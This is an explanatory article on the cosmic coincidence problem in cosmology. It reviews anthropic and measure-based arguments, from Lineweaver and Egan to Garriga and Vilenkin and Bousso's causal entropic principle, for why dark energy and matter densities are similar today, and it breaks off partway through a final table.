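# The cosmic coincidence problem: why dark energy and matter densities match now

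## What the coincidence is and how surprising it is

The cosmic coincidence problem is the puzzle of why the densities of matter and dark energy are similar today. Matter, including both atoms and dark matter, accounts for about 31 percent of the energy in the universe. Dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, accounts for about 69 percent. Being within a factor of about two is surprising because the density of matter falls as space expands, while that of dark energy stays constant or nearly so. The ratio of dark energy to matter was therefore once minute and will one day be huge. Cosmologists ask why people happen to measure it while it is close to one, a question often shortened to "why now?".

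The scale factor, written a, is the size of the universe relative to its size today, so a = 1 now. Doubling a spreads the same matter through eight times the volume, so matter density falls as 1/a³. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy is a cosmological constant, written Λ, which is an energy density of empty space that stays the same as the universe expands. Physicists also call it vacuum energy and write its density as ρ_Λ. When the universe was a tenth of its present size, matter was about 450 times as dense as dark energy. When the light of the cosmic microwave background was released, at a ≈ 1/1100, it was about 600 million times as dense. When the universe reaches ten times its present size, dark energy will be more than 2,000 times as dense as matter.

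### Two puzzles about Λ

Λ already posed another problem. Rough estimates from particle physics put the energy of empty space some 10¹²⁰ times higher than the value astronomers infer. Lineweaver and Egan, in *The Cosmic Coincidence as a Temporal Selection Effect* (2007), call this the smallness problem and distinguish it from the coincidence problem. The best-known response supposes a multiverse, a hypothetical collection of regions in which quantities such as Λ take different values. Galaxies do not form where ρ_Λ is more than about a hundred times the observed value, so no one exists there to measure it. This limits how large a Λ anyone could observe, but it does not by itself determine when they would observe it.

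In *Aspects of the cosmological "coincidence problem"* (2014), Velten, vom Marttens and Zimdahl credit Paul Steinhardt with first stating the coincidence problem, in the proceedings of a conference for Princeton University's 250th anniversary, published in 1997. A year later, Zlatev, Wang and Steinhardt presented the two difficulties together under separate names in *Quintessence, Cosmic Coincidence, and the Cosmological Constant*. Michael Turner used "Why now?", a phrase he borrowed from the figure skater Nancy Kerrigan, in a section heading of *Dark Energy and the New Cosmology* (2001).

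The suspicion behind the question is much older. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton discussed it in the early 1960s as an argument against Λ. They reasoned that if Λ mattered now, humans would be living at a special epoch, so presumably it does not. The supernova measurements of 1998 showed that it does, so distrust of this coincidence has already led to one wrong prediction about the contents of the universe.

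One common statement of the problem combines the coincidence with the smallness problem. Zlatev and colleagues observed that for the densities to match today, some process in the very early universe apparently had to set their ratio to a specific, infinitesimal value. Shimon (2022), in *Elucidation of 'Cosmic Coincidence'*, puts the required precision at 80 or more decimal places, counting from the era when the forces of particle physics may have been unified. But Shimon also notes that if dark energy were 20 orders of magnitude below matter today, so that there was no coincidence, the same calculation would still require about 60 decimal places. Most of the required precision therefore comes from the smallness problem, and the case that the coincidence is surprising has to rest on how narrow the period is in which the densities are comparable.

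### How long the densities stay comparable

With a 31/69 split, the ratio ρ_Λ/ρ_m is about 2.2 today and varies as 2.2a³. It equalled one when a³ was 0.45, at a ≈ 0.77. To turn sizes into dates one needs the rate of expansion, which in a flat universe depends only on the total density. Solving that equation for matter plus a constant gives

t = (2/3) t_Λ arcsinh √(ρ_Λ/ρ_m)

where t is the time since the big bang and t_Λ = √(3/Λ) is the timescale on which vacuum energy takes over. The function arcsinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, grows in proportion to its argument while the argument is small and only logarithmically once it is large. The joint fit in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) has Λ = 1.027 × 10⁻³⁵ per second squared, which makes t_Λ about 17.1 billion years. The rounded 31/69 split with an age of 13.8 billion years gives 17.4, and the dates below use that value.

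The densities of dark energy and matter were equal 3.6 billion years ago, when the universe was 10.2 billion years old. The Sun had formed about a billion years earlier, when dark energy already had roughly three quarters of the density of matter. The two densities are within a factor of ten of each other while the universe is between about 3.6 and 21.7 billion years old. Over that period the scale factor grows from 0.36 to 1.65, which is 1.5 "e-folds" (multiplications by 2.718). Egan (2009) gives the same figure for the period of comparable densities in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life*.

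The 18-billion-year window in which the two densities are within a factor of ten of each other looks brief on the axis cosmologists usually draw, which is logarithmic and gives each tenfold increase in time the same length. Some 65 powers of ten separate the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, from the death of the last stars, at about 10²² seconds. The window covers about four fifths of one power of ten, a little over 1 percent of the axis. A logarithmic axis is a decent choice because the great transitions of the early universe are spread over dozens of powers of ten and would vanish on a linear scale. On a linear scale, though, the densities have been within a factor of ten of each other for about three quarters of the history of the universe so far.

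Measuring in ordinary time does not necessarily resolve the puzzle. Lineweaver and Egan defined a closeness ratio r, the smaller density divided by the larger, which they put at about 0.4 today. They then calculated the probability of observing r at least that high if observations were equally likely everywhere along some axis. That probability depends as much on where the axis ends as on which axis is used.

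| Span of possible observing times | Even in time | Even in log time | Even in scale factor | Even in log scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to today | 60% | 0.6% | 50% | 1% |
| 380,000 years to 100 billion years | 8% | 7% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Planck time to the death of the last stars | 0.0008% | 0.6% | effectively zero | 0.001% |

Spreading probability evenly over ordinary time makes the coincidence less surprising only if we count just the past. If we include the long future, the coincidence looks far more surprising than it does when we spread probability evenly over logarithmic time. None of these distributions has a basis in physics. Each combines a guess about when observers exist with an assumption of typicality, which is that we are a random member of some class of observers. (The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin calls this the principle of mediocrity.) How surprising the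 coincidence is therefore depends on when observers are likely to exist, which is at least partly an astronomical question.

### Earth-like planets as a guide to observing times

Lineweaver and Egan tried to explain the coincidence using the ages of planets. They held Λ fixed at its observed value and asked when observers on rocky planets would first be able to measure the densities of dark energy and matter.

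The calculation starts from an estimate of how the rate of star formation has changed over cosmic time. The first Earth-like planets appear only about 2.5 billion years after the big bang, because earlier stars formed before there were enough heavy elements to build them. Lineweaver and Egan then shifted the curve of planet formation later by 4 billion years, roughly the time it took for observers to evolve on Earth, to get a curve for when new observers appear. The fraction of these planets that produce observers could be one in ten or one in a billion without affecting the result, as long as it does not change with time, because the calculation uses only the shape of the curve.

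They assumed a universe of 26 percent matter and 74 percent dark energy, in which r first reached its present value when the universe was 6.1 billion years old. They found that 68 percent of observers appear between then and now, and so see the two densities at least as close to each other as they are today. Given the uncertainty in the planet curve, that figure ranges from 59 to 82 percent.

The 68 percent figure is equivalent to the share of observers on Earth-like planets who emerge before humans do. In the model, the first observers emerge 4 billion years after the first planets form, when the universe is 6.5 billion years old. By then r had already passed its present value, so no observers are too early to see the coincidence, and only those who emerge later than humans miss it. The result therefore depends on the Earth having formed fairly late compared with other Earth-like planets.

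That makes the delay the weak point. Lineweaver and Egan varied it:

- With no delay at all, 55 percent of observers see densities as close as today's, because some now arrive while matter is still well ahead.
- With 8 billion years, the share is about 30 percent.
- Beyond 11 billion years it is close to zero.

The 4 billion years comes from a single case, and the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence may typically take far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts. Most stars would allow that much time, since 94 percent are lighter than the Sun and lighter stars burn longer. Lineweaver and Egan reply that life may need the ultraviolet light of a Sun-like star to get started, which would cap the delay at about 10 billion years. That is possible, but it is an ad hoc conjecture. The curve also includes only the first measurement by each new set of observers. If civilisations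 last and keep measuring, a typical measurement falls later than the curve implies.

Sivanandam (2012), in *Is the Cosmological Coincidence a Problem?*, objects on similar grounds that carbon-based life on planets may be a small, atypical fraction of all observers, and that the count would miss a slow-evolving majority. Sivanandam proposes counting measurements instead of observers.

### The case that there is no problem

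Matter can be measured in almost any era through its gravitational pull on luminous objects. Dark energy can be detected only through the expansion of the universe, so measuring it requires objects that are not gravitationally bound to the observer. Sivanandam estimated how many independent regions of that kind fit within the distance over which expansion can be observed. The number rises as more regions come into view while matter dominates, then falls as dark energy comes to dominate and acceleration carries them out of reach. It peaks when dark energy has half the density of matter. If measurements cluster around the time when they are easiest, most will find the two densities comparable. Sivanandam estimates that the probability of r exceeding 0.4 is close to one.

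That figure depends on the choice to spread probability evenly over r before weighting it. Without any weighting, the calculation would already give 60 percent. A stricter version weights each year of ordinary time by the number of available regions. The share of measurements made before any date then equals dark energy's share of the total density at that date. This version still supports the idea, but less strongly, giving a 38 percent chance of densities as close as today's and an 82 percent chance of a match within a factor of ten.

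Bianchi and Rovelli (2010), in *Why all these prejudices against a constant?*, go further and call the coincidence argument incorrect. They point out that if the universe expands forever, every moment is near the beginning, and it is meaningless to speak of a random moment in its history. One can only compare the present with a span of similar length, such as three times the universe's current age (41 billion years), and they find the densities comparable for more than half of that span. Their standard is generous, since they count atoms but not dark matter and accept a match within a factor of a hundred. If all matter is counted, the densities are within a factor of ten of each other for 44 percent of the span and as close as they are today for 16 percent, and neither fraction is small enough to overturn a theory.

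Bianchi and Rovelli also deny that humans should expect to be at a typical place or time. People live on land, for example, although most of the Earth's surface is water. Egan notes that a randomly chosen point in space has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of being as dense as our surroundings, and nobody thinks this calls for new physics. Observers need heavy elements and working stars, so they appear after heavy elements form and before stars burn out. Bianchi and Rovelli accept this much, although they describe themselves as furious opponents of anthropic arguments in physics.

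Shimon argues that the coincidence needs explaining only if we assume we are typical in cosmic time. But nobody can be typical in an endless stretch of time, because any finite period is a vanishing fraction of it. Shimon instead proposes spreading observers evenly over conformal time, which divides each interval by the scale factor at that moment. Conformal time is finite in an accelerating universe, with a total of 61 billion years, of which 45 billion have passed. With some further assumptions, the ratio of dark energy to matter should then fall between 0.20 and 3.46 with 68 percent probability, a range that includes the observed 2.2. But Shimon admits that the choice of time variable is arguably ad hoc, and recommends preferring whichever one makes the observations look least finely tuned. Because that rule favors variables that make the observations look unsurprising, the result is not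 evidence that they are.

Dropping typicality altogether is also a problem because, as Shimon (2025) argues in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, anyone who tests a theory against finite data assumes that the data are a fair sample of what could have been observed. It seems better to keep typicality and be explicit about the class of observers, as Lineweaver and Egan did, even if one doubts their figure of 4 billion years.

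### What a fixed Λ leaves unexplained

All these arguments take Λ as given. In *A New Perspective on Cosmic Coincidence Problems* (2000), Arkani-Hamed, Hall, Kolda and colleagues divided "why now?" into two questions: why humans do not live long after cosmic structure began to form, and why structure began to form at about t_Λ, the time when dark energy caught up with matter. Planet ages and stellar lifetimes help explain why t_obs, the time when observations are made, falls some billions of years after t_G, the time when most large galaxies form. They do not explain why t_G is close to t_Λ.

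Suppose ρ_Λ were a million times smaller. Then t_Λ would be a thousand times longer, about 17 trillion years. Galaxies would still have formed, and stars would have made carbon at about the same time. But 13.8 billion years after the big bang, cosmologists would find dark energy at about one part in a million of matter, far too little to notice. The planets in Lineweaver and Egan's argument would be just as old, but the coincidence would be gone. The best epoch for measuring in Sivanandam's argument would still arrive near t_Λ, but nearly all the Sun-like stars would have burned out long before. Bianchi and Rovelli accept that a question about orders of magnitude remains, but their answer starts from a universe with our value of Λ, which they regard as a constant of nature like any other. Explaining why t_Λ is close to the age of galaxies requires letting dark energy vary, either between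 regions of a multiverse or over time.

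## Garriga and Vilenkin: counting observers by counting galaxies

The limit that galaxy formation places on Λ in a multiverse comes from a 1987 calculation by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Galaxies grow because gravity draws matter into places that began slightly denser than average, and this growth effectively stops once dark energy dominates. Dark energy must therefore not overtake matter before the first galaxies form. Weinberg assumed that they formed when the universe was about a fifth of its present size. Matter was then more than a hundred times as dense as it is now, which caps ρ_Λ at roughly a hundred times today's matter density. (Other versions of the same argument give caps of up to 550.)

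A cap is not yet a prediction. The cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin reasoned that most observers live where most galaxies are, so a typical observer should see a Λ that allows many galaxies, which is smaller than the largest Λ that allows any. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, write the probability of observing a value between ρ_Λ and ρ_Λ + dρ_Λ as

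dP = P₀(ρ_Λ) ν(ρ_Λ) dρ_Λ

Here P₀ is the prior, which is how common each value of Λ is by volume before we take observers into account. The second factor, ν, is the number of galaxies that form per unit volume. It serves as the anthropic weight: we multiply the prior by it to account for how many observers would see each value of Λ. Nobody knows what fraction of galaxies contain observers, but this fraction cancels out as long as it does not depend on Λ.

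Astrophysicists can estimate ν. A patch of the early universe collapses into a galaxy only if its excess density passes a threshold, which rises as the cube root of ρ_Λ. The typical size of these excesses is called the density contrast, σ. The share of matter that ends up in galaxies therefore depends only on the ratio ρ_Λ/σ³.

### Why the prior might be flat

Weinberg argued that the prior should be flat, so that equal intervals of ρ_Λ are equally common. Whatever sets Λ presumably operates at the energies of particle physics, so the prior should change appreciably only over enormous ranges of ρ_Λ. The values that allow galaxies cover a tiny part of any such range, and almost any smooth curve is nearly flat over a short enough interval. There is also no known reason for the prior to spike or dip near zero.

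Garriga and Vilenkin examined explicit models and found that the prior for ρ_Λ is not automatically flat. In one family of models, the energy of a slowly changing field acts as Λ. Quantum fluctuations during inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe, leave the field with different values in different regions. If all field values are equally common, the prior is flat only where the energy changes at a steady rate as the field changes. But for the energy to look constant, it must change so slowly that even the narrow range of energies that allows galaxies corresponds to a huge range of field values, and the rate may not be steady across all of it. Some of these models give a flat prior, while others favor small values of ρ_Λ, which fits the observations better.

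In *Solutions to the cosmological constant problems* (2000), Garriga and Vilenkin looked at models in which Λ changes in discrete steps. They concluded that a flat prior in these models "has to be enforced in order to fit observations". So the flat prior is a reasonable default, but a theory of the early universe could overturn it.

### From star lifetimes to t_Λ

In *The Cosmological Constant and the Time of Its Dominance*, Garriga, Livio and Vilenkin explained the coincidence by arguing that observers exist near the time of galaxy formation, t_G, and that t_G is close to t_Λ.

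Most stars form at about the same time as the large galaxies, and carbon production peaks less than a billion years after star formation does. Stars roughly like the Sun, which can keep planets habitable for long periods, burn for 5 to 20 billion years. Observers should therefore appear no more than about one stellar lifetime after t_G. (Lineweaver and Egan's planet ages are a more detailed version of this step.) Garriga and colleagues define the time of observation, t_obs, as the moment when a civilization first becomes able to measure Λ, so the argument does not depend on how long civilizations last. Since t_G is a few billion years, t_obs is within an order of magnitude of it. The argument relies on the observed fact that stars burn for about as long as galaxies take to form, but does not explain it.

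The second step depends on the flat prior. Regions with t_Λ far below t_G have no galaxies, while those with t_Λ far above t_G have plenty but are rare. Because ρ_Λ is proportional to 1/t_Λ², a region where t_Λ is ten times the minimum needed for galaxies has a ρ_Λ one hundredth of the maximum. Under a flat prior, only 1 percent of the ρ_Λ values that allow galaxies are that small or smaller, and three quarters of them put t_Λ within a factor of two of the minimum. Most regions with galaxies should therefore have a t_Λ not much longer than galaxy formation requires.

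That sketch treats galaxy formation as all or nothing. The full calculation gives a distribution for t_G/t_Λ with a median of about 1.5 and a broad peak between 0.3 and 5. Garriga and colleagues define t_Λ as the time when dark energy is 1.38 times as dense as matter. That time is two thirds of √(3/Λ), or 11.6 billion years in our universe. Defining t_Λ as √(3/Λ) instead gives a median of 1.0 and a peak from about 0.2 to 3.3.

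Their formula places about 96 percent of all galaxies in the broad peak, and our region sits near its lower edge. Garriga and colleagues put the assembly of giant galaxies at between an eighth and a third of the universe's present age, which is 0.15 to 0.4 on their scale. Only about 1 to 5 percent of galaxies in the multiverse would form that early relative to t_Λ. The calculation explains why the two times are within an order of magnitude, but also implies that dark energy took over later here than for most observers.

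Garriga and Vilenkin also showed that the coincidence does not require Λ to vary. In this version, Λ is the same everywhere but the density contrast differs from region to region, with small contrasts more common. Galaxies form later where the contrast is smaller, and few form where it is too small for them to do so before dark energy dominates. Most galaxies therefore lie in regions where the contrast is just large enough, and they form near t_Λ. If regions become eight times rarer with each doubling of the contrast, the distribution of t_G/t_Λ is identical to the one for a varying Λ. This version explains the coincidence but not why Λ is small.

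### Whether our Λ is typical

If we are typical observers, our Λ should not be unusual among the values that observers see. Garriga and Vilenkin report that in 1998 Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, assuming a flat prior, found a 5 to 10 percent chance of a Λ as small as ours or smaller. That is somewhat low, but much better than a mismatch of 120 orders of magnitude.

Later work widened the gap between Weinberg's cap on ρ_Λ and the observed value. In 2007, *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, by Bousso, Harnik and colleagues, revisited the cap after astronomers had found dwarf galaxies that formed when the universe was about a tenth of its present size. Given those galaxies, requiring only that some galaxies exist allows ρ_Λ up to about 5,000 times today's matter density, whereas the observed ratio in the paper's data is 2.3. With a flat prior, the chance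 of a value that low is about 1 in 2,000.

Weighting by the number of observers helps, because large values of Λ leave fewer galaxies. The usual method is to count observers per baryon (a proton or neutron), using the share of baryons that end up in galaxies as a stand-in. The answer then depends on how small a galaxy can be and still host observers. Bousso and colleagues tried three minimum masses:

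| Smallest galaxy that counts | Reason for the choice | Median Λ relative to ours | How far our value falls below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million Suns | Smallest galaxies detected | Nearly 1,000 times | 3.5σ |
| 1 billion Suns | Smaller galaxies may lose their heavy elements | More than 100 times | 2.9σ |
| 1 trillion Suns | About as large as the Milky Way | 22 times | 1.8σ |

In the last column, σ means a standard deviation, not the density contrast. Only the last choice makes our Λ tolerably typical, and Bousso and colleagues see no compelling argument for that choice. The early calculations also counted galaxies of roughly this size. In *On making predictions in a multiverse*, Aguirre warns that such choices can become circular, because it is easy to end up assuming that only galaxies like ours support life.

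Counting stars avoids the need to choose a minimum mass. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, used an analytic model of how gas cools and turns into stars inside clumps of dark matter. They varied Λ from zero to 100,000 times the observed value, kept the rest of physics fixed, and followed star formation indefinitely into the future. They assumed a flat prior and made the number of observers proportional to the fraction of ordinary matter that ever becomes stars.

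That fraction is 23 percent in our universe and peaks at about 27 percent when Λ is a tenth of ours. It falls slowly at larger Λ, dropping below 5 percent only when Λ is more than 100 times ours. This decline is too slow to offset the flat prior, which makes large values far more common. The median observer therefore sees a Λ 539 times ours, and the chance of observing a value no larger than ours is 0.5 percent.

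Sorini and colleagues compare their 0.5 percent with higher figures from other calculations: 12.9 percent from simulations by Oh and colleagues, 6.7 to 9.7 percent from a model by Sudoh and colleagues, and 1.9 to 2.5 percent from simulations by Barnes and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is about how well stars form in universes with a large Λ, which nobody can observe. Sorini and colleagues do not explicitly model the energy that giant black holes release into their galaxies. Including it might suppress late star formation where Λ is large, which would raise their figure. Ending the count at 20.7 billion years, as Barnes and colleagues did, raises it only to 0.7 percent.

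The choice of prior matters more. If equal intervals of the energy scale behind Λ, rather than of ρ_Λ, were equally common, the chance would be 39 percent. But Sorini and colleagues know of no independent argument for that prior, and choosing it because it gives the right answer would make the reasoning circular.

A large typical Λ also weakens the explanation of "why now?". Once dark energy dominates, its ratio to matter grows exponentially, so the ratio can differ greatly between times that are only a factor of a few apart. It is about 100 at twice t_Λ and about 2,000 at three times t_Λ. In a region where Λ is 30 times ours, t_Λ is about 3.2 billion years after the big bang. If a galaxy forms there at that time, observers who appear in it 4 billion years later find dark energy more than 200 times as dense as matter.

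Sorini and colleagues found that when Λ is 100 times ours, it takes about 20 billion years for half of all stars to form, and by then dark energy is some 10¹⁴ times as dense as matter. Galaxies may stop assembling near t_Λ, but in this model they keep making stars long afterwards. If the model is right, most observers in the multiverse see no coincidence. *A Testable Solution of the Cosmological Constant and Coincidence Problems* (2010) fixes the time of observation at 13.77 billion years and finds that a coincidence between that age and the timescale of Λ is not atypical under a flat prior. But fixing the time leaves out the late observers who would see no coincidence.

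### The runaway when density contrast varies

So far only one quantity has varied at a time. If Λ varies across a multiverse, the density contrast may well vary too, and then the argument can fail badly. Because galaxy formation depends on ρ_Λ/σ³, doubling the contrast allows galaxies to form with eight times as much dark energy. Under a flat prior, eight times as many regions fall in that wider range. Unless regions become more than eight times rarer with each doubling of the contrast, most galaxies will be in regions with the highest contrast available and an enormous Λ, unlike our own.

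Garriga and colleagues recognized this in 1999 and assumed a prior steep enough to prevent it. Such a prior shifts the prediction in the opposite direction, towards low contrast, small Λ and galaxies that form ever later. They argued that cooling stops this shift, because a gas cloud with the mass of a large galaxy that collapses later than about 30 billion years after the big bang is too thin and cool to break up into stars. Both t_G and t_Λ should then be roughly 30 billion years, which preserves the coincidence. The predicted contrast at the time the cosmic microwave background was released is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, compared with an observed value of about 3 × 10⁻³.

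This is a decent match for such a crude calculation, but it depends on a prior that Garriga and colleagues assumed rather than derived. Letting more quantities vary can weaken the argument. Aguirre calls it "relatively clean" when only Λ varies, but notes that universes with 10¹⁷ times our Λ could arguably support observers if the density contrast and the number of photons per baryon also vary. Bousso and colleagues expect their own way of counting to avoid this problem almost entirely.

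### What to count

A more basic objection to counting galaxies is that other things seem just as reasonable to count. Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda*, weighted each universe by the largest number of observations its inhabitants could ever make. A universe with a positive Λ never cools below a minimum temperature, which is proportional to √ρ_Λ. Observers can make the most observations by collecting all the energy they can and using it only once the universe has cooled to that minimum. A smaller Λ leaves more matter within reach and lowers the minimum temperature, so it allows more observations.

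Starkman and Trotta kept the flat prior but counted possible observations instead of galaxies. They found a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that Λ would be at least as large as ours, which makes our value look far too large, whereas counting galaxies makes it look too small.

The figure itself deserves little confidence. For values well below ours, this weighting gives every tenfold interval of ρ_Λ about the same probability, so the result depends on the smallest value allowed. Starkman and Trotta set this minimum at 10⁻³⁷⁷ of our value, based on an estimate of the number of possible vacuum states in string theory. If the minimum were a ten-billionth of our value, the chance would be roughly 3 in 10,000. They also assumed that observers are rare enough not to compete for energy. They claim only that their weighting is no worse than counting galaxies.

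Garriga and colleagues' definition of t_obs offers a partial answer. If we want to explain why a civilization notices the coincidence when it first measures Λ, the trillions of measurements it might make later are irrelevant. That seems a fair description of our situation, but it is still a choice about which observers to count. Aguirre distinguishes three such choices. We can ask what a random piece of matter would find around it, what a random observer would see, or what we should expect to see next given everything we already know. These questions have different answers, and Aguirre finds no obviously correct choice among them.

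A multiverse may contain infinitely many observers for every value of Λ, so comparing their numbers requires a rule, called a measure. Counting observers per baryon is one choice of rule. Bousso and colleagues ask why it should matter how efficiently a universe turns baryons into observers if it has infinitely many of both. They add that counting per photon would give a different answer if the ratio of baryons to photons differs between universes, and that some universes may contain nothing we would recognize as a baryon.

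Even if we agree on which observers to count, we still need a rule for assigning probabilities to what we observe. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, compares two rules for people who do not know which of many identical observers they are. The first makes the probability of seeing a given Λ proportional to the expected number of observers who see it, as the galaxy-counting formula does. The second keeps the physical probability of each possible multiverse that contains any observers, then treats us as a random observer within it.

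The two rules give different distributions for Λ when there are few universes. If there is probably only one universe, and it is sure to contain at least one observer, the second rule leaves a flat prior flat, so a universe with a billion observers is no more probable than a universe with one. As the number of universes grows, the two distributions converge. The choice of rule therefore doesn't matter in a large multiverse, but it does if the other universes are only hypothetical. Sorini and colleagues say the calculation is the same whether the other universes exist or are merely possible, but that is false under the second rule.

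The defenders reply that none of this makes anthropic prediction empty. Garriga and Vilenkin ask for a model that specifies how a quantity varies and how to calculate the probabilities, and they accept that it can then be ruled out at, say, the 95 percent confidence level. The defenders can also cite a successful prediction. Before the supernova results of 1998, when most physicists still expected ρ_Λ to be zero, an anthropic calculation had put it at no more than about ten times the matter density and probably close to that limit.

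The flat-prior model, though, meets its defenders' own standard with the figures from Oh and colleagues but not with those from Sorini and colleagues. Garriga and Vilenkin prefer to apply the method to quantities that do not affect poorly understood processes such as star formation, but the newer calculations suggest that Λ does affect star formation.

The defenders also argue that the alternatives do not explain the coincidence. Vilenkin points out in *Cosmological constant problems and their solutions* that the density contrast determines when galaxies form. A theory that derived exactly the right Λ from particle physics would still not explain why t_G is close to t_Λ unless it also accounted for the contrast. Vilenkin raises the same objection to k-essence, a form of changing dark energy that begins to act like Λ only after matter dominates.

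## Bousso and colleagues: counting observers inside one causal region

Raphael Bousso and co-authors replaced the count per baryon with a count inside a single finite region of space and time. They needed a rule of this kind because of eternal inflation. A vacuum with positive energy can decay into other kinds of vacuum, but the space between the decays expands too fast for them to fill it, so the process never ends. Each decay starts a bubble containing an infinite universe. Bousso points out in *New Scale Factor Measure* (2012) that a single long-lived vacuum with positive energy is enough to cause eternal inflation, and that our vacuum qualifies unless it decays within a few billion years.

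In an eternally inflating universe, everything that can happen happens infinitely many times, and a ratio of two infinities depends on the order of counting. For example, half of all whole numbers are even if we list them in the usual order, but a third are if we list two odd numbers for every even one. Describing the observer in more detail doesn't help, because infinitely many observers fit any finite description. The problem of choosing a counting rule, or measure, is called the measure problem. Physicists have dropped several measures for conflicting badly with observation, for instance by implying that most observers are brief random fluctuations in empty space.

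### Why keep only one region

The argument for a single region comes from black holes. Considerable evidence suggests that an evaporating black hole returns the information that fell into it. Anything that falls in would then exist in two copies at once, one inside the hole and one in the outgoing radiation, which quantum mechanics forbids. But no observer can see both copies, because no signal can connect them. The contradiction disappears if a theory only has to describe what one observer can see.

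In 2007, Bousso and colleagues applied the same restriction to cosmology, where accelerating expansion also puts most of the universe permanently out of any observer's reach. The idea that physics only has to describe one region at a time motivates the rule of comparing universes by counting the observers in one region of each, but does not imply it.

The region can be defined in two ways. The causal patch contains everything that can send a signal to the far-future end of a worldline, the path of one object through space and time. The causal diamond is the part of the patch that can also receive signals sent from the same worldline at the end of inflation, when the universe filled with hot matter. The 2007 paper uses the diamond, while the later papers mostly use the patch.

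Both regions empty out after t_Λ because the expansion carries matter away. Before t_Λ, the matter in the diamond grows with time and does not depend on Λ, while the matter in the patch is roughly constant and proportional to t_Λ.

### Counting entropy in the diamond

In their 2007 paper, Bousso and colleagues assume that the number of observations is proportional to the entropy that matter produces inside the diamond, which they call the Causal Entropic Principle. This avoids guessing what observers need, because any observation uses up free energy and so increases entropy, whatever the observer is made of. A process produces entropy roughly equal to the number of particles of light or heat that it spreads its energy among.

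In our universe, most of this entropy comes from dust. Stars release about 7 million electronvolts for each proton they burn, mostly as visible light. Dust absorbs about half of that light and re-emits it in the infrared, turning each visible photon into more than a hundred lower-energy ones. Quasars, supernovae and cooling galaxies produce less entropy. The cosmic microwave background doesn't count because its photons were produced before they entered the diamond, and Bousso and colleagues exclude the entropy of black-hole horizons by choice. A universe without heavy elements would have no dust, so its weight would be about a hundred times smaller, even without assuming that life needs heavy elements.

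The anthropic weight for each value of Λ is the total entropy:

ΔS = ∫ V(t) s(t) dt

Here V is the comoving volume of the diamond, which measures how much matter it contains, and s is the entropy produced per unit of that volume per year.

Suppose first that s is constant. The diamond contains a substantial amount of matter only for a period of about t_Λ, and the maximum amount is also proportional to t_Λ. The total entropy is therefore proportional to t_Λ², which is proportional to 1/ρ_Λ. A flat prior makes each tenfold range of ρ_Λ ten times as common as the range below it, but each region in the higher range has a tenth of the weight. The two effects cancel, so every tenfold range is equally likely.

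Because s changes over time, it favors a particular Λ. It peaks between 2 and 3.5 billion years after the big bang, once many stars have formed and before the brighter ones have burned out. The diamond contains the most matter at 0.23 t_Λ, or 3.9 billion years in our universe. If Λ is much larger, the diamond has emptied before s peaks. The diamond grows for longer if Λ is much smaller, but it gains little extra entropy, and regions with so small a Λ are rare.

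A region with 100 times our ρ_Λ has a t_Λ of 1.67 billion years, so its diamond contains the most matter after only 0.4 billion years, and that maximum is a tenth of ours. At 2 billion years, when the peak in entropy production starts, 4 percent of that matter remains, about 130 times less than our diamond contains at the same age. At 3.5 billion years, when the peak ends, 0.3 percent remains, over 3,000 times less than in ours. The flat prior makes such regions only 100 times as common, which is not enough to compensate.

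Bousso and colleagues ran the full calculation with two published histories of star formation, one from Nagamine and colleagues and one from Hopkins and Beacom. The densities below are in units of 10⁻¹²³ of the Planck density, which is the natural scale for vacuum energy. The observed value is 1.25 in these units.

| Star formation history | Peak of entropy production | Median ρ_Λ | 1σ range |
|---|---|---|---|
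| Nagamine and colleagues | 2.3 billion years | 5.6 | 0.42 to 58 |
| Hopkins and Beacom | 3.3 billion years | 2.1 | 0.24 to 14 |

If these distributions are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic axis, 30 to 40 percent of observers see a Λ no larger than ours. This is much better than the result from counting galaxies or stars, and it doesn't require choosing a minimum galaxy mass for life.

The principle explains "why now?" less well. When entropy production peaked, matter was still 10 to 30 times as dense as dark energy. Today our diamond contains about an eighth of its maximum matter, and stars shine roughly a tenth as brightly as at their peak, so entropy production in the diamond has fallen to around a hundredth of its highest rate. If observers appeared in proportion to entropy production, most would have lived long before us. Allowing several billion years for observers to evolve would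 help, but the principle was meant to avoid such assumptions about observers.

The calculation also assumes that matter is spread evenly through the diamond. Phillips and Albrecht (2009), in *Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Λ*, note that if a worldline is inside a cluster of galaxies, the cluster always stays within its diamond, which therefore never completely empties. The matter left is only about a billionth of the maximum, but it has an enormous amount of time to produce entropy. A black hole of 10 million solar masses would take about 10⁸⁶ years to evaporate and release an entropy of about 10⁹¹, compared with 10⁸⁶ from all the starlight in the diamond. The prediction for Λ either still holds or changes dramatically, depending on how one averages over worldlines and whether one counts evaporation.

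### The multiverse force

The 2007 calculation varies only Λ. Bousso, Hall and Nomura (2009), in *Multiverse Understanding of Cosmological Coincidences*, let up to four quantities vary together and look for boundaries beyond which observers become rare. If regions of the multiverse become more common as their values approach such a boundary, most observers live just inside it. The physics of cooling gas or forming galaxies determines where the boundary is, so the prediction requires only rough knowledge of the multiverse.

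Bousso and colleagues use a number p, called the multiverse force, to describe how steeply probability rises toward the boundary. If the probability per logarithmic interval of some quantity x grows as xᵖ up to a boundary x_b, a fraction (x/x_b)ᵖ of observers see a value below x. A flat prior for ρ_Λ has p = 1, so half of observers see a value within a factor of two of the boundary.

When two quantities vary, a single boundary may not be enough to stop a runaway, such as the one to high density contrast and large Λ. A second boundary can stop it if the force points towards the corner where the two boundaries meet. Bousso, Hall and Nomura add boundaries one at a time. In their paper, t_obs is the delay between the formation of a galaxy's halo (the clump of mostly dark matter around it) and the appearance of observers, not the time since the big bang.

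| Quantity allowed to vary | Boundary | What the step assumes | Our universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of halos | Gas in thin halos cannot cool | Low densities are more common | 40 times the minimum |
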